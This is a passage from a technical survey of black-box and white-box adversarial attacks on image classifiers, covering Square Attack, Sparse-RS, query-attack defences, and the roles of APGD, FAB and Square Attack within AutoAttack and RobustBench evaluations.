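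Post-averaging, a defence by Yuping Lin and colleagues, averages the network's outputs over random points around the input. It looked highly robust on ImageNet under PGD, but Square Attack fooled the network on almost every image. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under Square Attack.

Square Attack did worst when it had to make the model give one particular wrong answer under an l_2 limit. On Inception v3, it failed on 33.5% of images within 60,000 queries. Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, failed on 24.5%, and SimBA, which tries small steps in fixed directions, failed on 25.5%. Under an l_inf limit, Square Attack succeeded on every image, but it needed 4,584 queries on average, over twenty times as many as when any wrong answer counted.

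### Sparse-RS and other successors

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then applied random search, in *Sparse-RS*, to changes that affect only a few pixels but can be of any size. Each step swaps some of the altered pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap if the margin shrinks. By changing 150 of an image's 50,176 pixels, the method fooled a VGG network on every ImageNet image, using 171 queries on average.

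By changing only 50 pixels, Sparse-RS raised that network's error to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for a white-box attack based on PGD. Gradients are less helpful here because an attack can't move gradually from one choice of 50 pixels to another. Gradients helped more with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3% of images and the best version of Sparse-RS on 87.8%.

Other researchers have since tried to improve on Square Attack's search or its shapes. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) kept the squares but replaced random search with a group of candidates that move towards a common point. This method needed 227, 96 and 40 queries on average, more than Square Attack's 197, 73 and 31.

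*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) achieved a modest gain by recolouring compact regions of similar colour instead of squares. On 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to be robust, it raised the share of misclassified images by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack, with 1,000 queries and a threshold of 4/255.

In their results, the older Parsimonious attack of 2019, which uses squares on a fixed grid, did better than Square Attack on 16 of the 19 models, though always by less than a point. Square Attack was far ahead on the normally trained ResNet-50, at 84.6% to 72.0%, so its speed advantage is clearest on undefended networks.

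Attackers can reduce the number of queries further by using a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the target. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks and ranked MCG, which uses surrogates, first among those that use the model's scores. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, cite that benchmark as evidence that Square Attack is the strongest, but this can be true only among attacks without surrogates.

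### Vision transformers

Square Attack also works on vision transformers, although the argument for squares relies on convolutional filters and transformers divide the image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) gave the attack 1,000 queries per image at a threshold of 0.05. It succeeded on 97.9% of images for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 99.5% for the convolutional network ResNet-50.

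Some newer networks resist Square Attack better. Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries at the same threshold and found 15.1% robust accuracy for MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers, but only 1.6% for a convolutional WideResNet. Zheng and colleagues found ViT-B/16 harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50. But they found the same for ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional, so the lack of convolutions is probably not the main reason. They attribute the difference to smoother decision boundaries.

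### Defences against query attacks

When an attacker sends hundreds of nearly identical images, an online service can detect the attack by comparing the queries. *Blacklight* (2020) computes a short fingerprint of every query and flags those that closely match an earlier one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also examines how successive queries are related, and reports more robust detection than Blacklight. These systems protect online services, but they don't hinder a researcher who tests a model directly.

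Other defences distort the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at every query. The predicted class stays the same, but the margin fluctuates. If a small factor makes one margin look tiny, Square Attack stores that value as its best, so better images found later look worse.

On an undefended ResNet-50, Dashtbani and colleagues reproduced the original result almost exactly, with 100% success and 74 queries on average. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 0.5 and 1,000 cut success to 48.5%. The successful runs used an average of only 14 of the 10,000 queries allowed, so the attack either succeeded almost at once or failed. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers per image raised the attack's success rate only from 36.3% to 42.5%. Dividing one difference between logits by another may work better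 for the attacker, because the random factor cancels out.

Fu and colleagues show how much such results depend on the attacker's tactics. They tested AAA, a 2022 defence that bends the relation between the true margin and the one the attacker sees, and their own Dashed Line Defense, which makes that relation jump. They ran Square Attack in its plain form, in a form that switches between lowering and raising the margin whenever it gets stuck, and in a form that sometimes accepts a worse image (annealing). The robust accuracies on the WideResNet were:

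| Defence | Plain | Switching | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Switching removes much of AAA's protection but has almost no effect on Dashed Line. Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% as their defence's worst case, but the annealing attack that produced it is weak, because it left 58.1% even with no defence. A stronger adaptive attack could lower the 60.9% considerably.

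Javeri and colleagues instead choose the returned scores so that their slope points away from the direction the attacker needs. This defense cut Square Attack's success on ViT-B/16 from 97.9% to 33.8%. Neither averaging nor switching did better than the plain attack.

Random scaling, Dashed Line and the method of Javeri and colleagues all leave the predicted class unchanged, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. These methods make adversarial examples harder to find through queries, but they don't make the network more robust. A researcher with full access can remove the distortion and attack the original scores.

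## What the two attacks contribute to AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs two gradient-based attacks with a fixed threshold, followed by FAB and Square Attack, and counts an image as broken if any of the four finds an adversarial example. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance because many defences had looked robust only because PGD was badly tuned. They chose four dissimilar attacks because different methods fail on different models. FAB and Square Attack are therefore useful to the extent that they break images the other attacks miss.

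### The four attacks

The two gradient-based attacks both use APGD (Auto-PGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range, and each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks whether to halve the step size after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no higher loss since. After each halving it continues from the best image so far, so the search gradually becomes more local. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD on 49 models, and APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on 36 of them with the cross-entropy loss.

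AutoAttack first runs APGD once on the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large. It then uses the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio), which avoids that problem:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0, with 3 for the correct class, the loss is −2/3, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier errs. The choice of loss can make a large difference to the measured robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% accuracy, robust accuracy under APGD was 78.94% with the cross-entropy loss and 44.50% with the DLR loss.

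The targeted version replaces the logit of the strongest wrong class in the numerator with that of a chosen class t, and replaces z_π3 in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and t ranked third, and APGD would have no gradient to follow. AutoAttack runs this version against nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10.

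Targeted FAB comes next, also with nine target classes, and Square Attack is last, with a single run of 5,000 queries. Its squares start about 29 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and shrink to about 4.

The attacks run in this order, and each receives only the images that survived the earlier ones, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *RobustBench*. This saves time, because one success is enough to count an image as broken. It also gives the early attacks credit for images that FAB or Square Attack could have broken too.

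### What each attack breaks on its own

For their 2020 study, Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on 49 deterministic models, meaning models that always give the same output for the same input. The full ensemble found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's authors had reported on all but one model, and the gap exceeded ten points on 13. (*Auto-ART* (2026) wrongly says that this happened in most cases.)

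FAB alone beat the reported figure on 39 models. Square Attack did so on 17, including all nine MNIST models but only eight of the other 40. These counts partly reflect how weak the original evaluations were, and they don't show what AutoAttack would lose without either attack. Four CIFAR-10 models from the study show how much that can vary:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Best single attack | All four attacks | Further images broken |
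|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 89.69% | 59.54% (targeted APGD) | 59.53% | 1 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 92.82% | 29.10% (FAB) | 26.93% | 217 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square Attack) | 18.50% | 194 |
| Chan et al. | 93.79% | 0.53% (targeted APGD) | 0.26% | 27 |

The counts in the last column are out of 10,000 test images. Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training with extra unlabelled data, and on their model the other three attacks together broke one image that targeted APGD had not. FAB was the strongest attack on the Wang and Zhang model, but the other three together broke 217 images that FAB had not.

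The model of Xiao and colleagues uses the k-winners-take-all defence, whose output jumps as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples within the threshold, leaving robust accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack doesn't need useful gradients and did much better, although 5,000 queries were too few. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

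FAB also failed on the model of Chan and colleagues, but there the gradients were still useful. Targeted FAB left 58.13% robust accuracy, while targeted APGD left 0.53%. This is probably because FAB uses the size of the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, while APGD in l_inf uses only the gradient's signs. If the gradient at one point is unusually large or small, FAB misjudges the distance, but the signs can still give the right direction. Targeting seems to have made FAB less effective, since untargeted FAB with five restarts had left 15.58%.

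### What remains after APGD

A public log of a standard AutoAttack run, on a CIFAR-10 model with a threshold of 8/255, gives the number of images each attack broke and the time it took:

| Attack | Images attacked | Images broken | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 9,327 | 1,937 | 0.5 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 7,390 | 282 | 3.5 |
| FAB, targeted | 7,108 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 13.2 |

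FAB and Square Attack took 83% of the running time and together broke one image. FAB would probably have broken many more if it had run first, but for this model the two attacks served almost entirely as a check on APGD. The result can't be extended to models with masked gradients, where APGD may miss far more images that the other attacks can break.

### Two versions and two claims about the best attack

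The FAB paper says that FAB was the best single attack in most cases, but the final AutoAttack paper says the same of targeted APGD. The two statements fit different versions of AutoAttack.

Version 1, from March 2020, ran untargeted FAB, and untargeted APGD on each loss, with five restarts each. FAB was the best single attack on 22 of the 33 deterministic models, all 22 of them on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack was best or tied for best on all six MNIST models. Even then, APGD on the DLR loss was the safest choice. It was never more than 11 points behind the best attack, while FAB was up to 59 points behind and Square Attack up to 70.

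Version 2 followed in August 2020. Croce and Hein's public code, *AutoAttack* (2020), explains that the targeted versions make the test faster, more accurate and usable with many classes. On CIFAR-10, FAB went from 500 iterations per image to 900 much cheaper ones. APGD gained more from the change than FAB did, as these robust accuracies show:

| CIFAR-10 model | APGD on DLR, version 1 | FAB, version 1 | APGD on DLR, version 2 | FAB, version 2 |
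|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song et al. | 57.79% | 57.37% | 56.51% | 56.86% |
| Pang et al. 2019, first model | 8.61% | 4.54% | 1.74% | 2.45% |
| Pang et al. 2019, second model | 0.26% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

FAB led on all three models in version 1 and trailed on all three in version 2, although its results had improved. The ensemble also improved, lowering robust accuracy by up to 2.1 percentage points on 24 of the 27 CIFAR-10 models that appear in both versions. Robust accuracy rose only on the model of Xiao and colleagues, from 17.99% to 18.50%, and that of Chan and colleagues, from 0.18% to 0.26%. On the six MNIST models, where Square Attack was already the strongest attack, version 2 brought no improvement.

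### Randomised models

Some defences add random steps to the network, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. FAB is poorly suited to these models because it looks for the smallest change, so it returns an image on the decision boundary or just past it. A small random shift in the network can restore the correct answer. APGD usually takes the image further into the wrong class because it keeps raising the loss within the threshold.

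Croce and Hein cite FAB's results on the JEM models of Grathwohl and colleagues as confirmation. On one of them, at a threshold of 8/255, FAB left 66.48% robust accuracy, while APGD on the cross-entropy loss left 7.19%. But they say that randomness has little influence on this model, so FAB may have had other difficulties with it.

For more strongly randomised models, Croce and Hein left FAB out and had Square Attack average the loss over 20 passes before accepting a change. They gave it only 1,000 iterations to limit computation. On an ensemble by Wang and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, while the attacks together reduced it to 45.56%. The version of AutoAttack now offered for randomised models runs APGD on both losses, averaging 20 gradients at every step, and includes neither FAB nor Square Attack.

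### RobustBench and the warning flags

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in October 2020. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model for which they consider a standard test unreliable:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round the input to a few values, since this disables gradient-based attacks;
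- randomised models, which give attackers noisy gradients and whose robust accuracy itself varies from run to run;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, since computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These rules also exclude many of the models on which Square Attack might be most useful. RobustBench has no ranking for MNIST, the dataset on which Square Attack did best in 2020.

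If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, the model is probably masking its gradients. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic warnings to AutoAttack, one of which appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have run. At the time of the RobustBench paper, only one of about 100 entries in the l_inf and l_2 rankings had a flag, the model of Xiao and colleagues. Its claimed robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack had reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack on the model with 30 restarts, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

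Other warnings tell the user when a model appears to break RobustBench's rules. There is no similar alarm for FAB.

### Adaptive attacks and cheaper ensembles

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, and an adaptive attack designed for a particular model may find many more adversarial examples.

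*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that automates part of that design work. It tries different attacks, losses and settings, and can remove or replace parts of the network that block gradients. On 10 of 24 models, it found adversarial examples for a further 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain was on a defence that also rejects suspicious inputs, because AutoAttack has no way to evade that rejection. Another was on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at a threshold of 4/255, where the tool reduced robust accuracy to 17.70%, compared with 64.91% under AutoAttack, when each attack had 30 seconds per image.

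This search also used FAB and Square Attack, though in different forms from those in AutoAttack. Ordinary FAB helped to break one defence that uses a detector, and Square Attack with the DLR loss helped to break the defence that rejects inputs.

On five leading RobustBench models, however, the tool used only variants of APGD, and its results were within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's. The attacks it found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but the tool was slower on all five models when search time was included.

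Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, looked for an ensemble that could be reused without a new search. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that breaks the most additional images per iteration. Each new attack can only add images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the gains tend to shrink as the ensemble grows. They use this property to prove that, on the model and images used to build it, the ensemble reaches at least 63% of the best possible success rate for the same number of iterations.

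Their candidate attacks included FAB but not Square Attack. The final l_2 ensemble contains only APGD on the two losses and MultiTargeted, another gradient-based attack that aims at one class at a time. Their ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 45 leading RobustBench models in l_inf and l_2, although the gains were often only a few hundredths of a point.

Neither study reran AutoAttack without FAB or Square Attack, but the studies and the log together suggest that conventional adversarially trained models would score almost the same without the two attacks. The minimum-norm ensemble of Scionis and colleagues nearly matched AutoAttack in l_inf without using either one. RobustBench's tutorial recommends the two APGD attacks as a first check that needs little computation, while Croce and colleagues keep all four attacks for the official ranking because the full test is more accurate.

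### AutoAttack in 2026

Researchers still use AutoAttack to evaluate new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses it for evaluation. Researchers in related fields use AutoAttack too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak their training data, runs its four attacks on 1,024 images per model.

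Robust accuracy has also risen, from 66.56% at 8/255 for the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench's collection in early 2022 to 71.07% for the model in the log above.

For each model, RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For a network with a "stable neural ODE" block, a copy of the ranking in Carlini's *Initial Query* gives the lowest accuracy as 64.20%. That figure comes from adding adversarial examples that APGD had made on a related network without the block, a transfer attack that AutoAttack doesn't include.

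Other weaknesses come from the attacks' objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give the network extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack aims for any class other than the correct one, and a dummy class is often the easiest to reach. The attack then stops without defeating the defence, and the paper reports that this leads to severe overestimates of robustness. FAB and Square Attack can't correct the error, because they also stop at a dummy class.

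*Auto-ART* describes a problem in which one term of the loss can have a much larger gradient than the other and pull the attack in a poor direction. Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for this problem, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.
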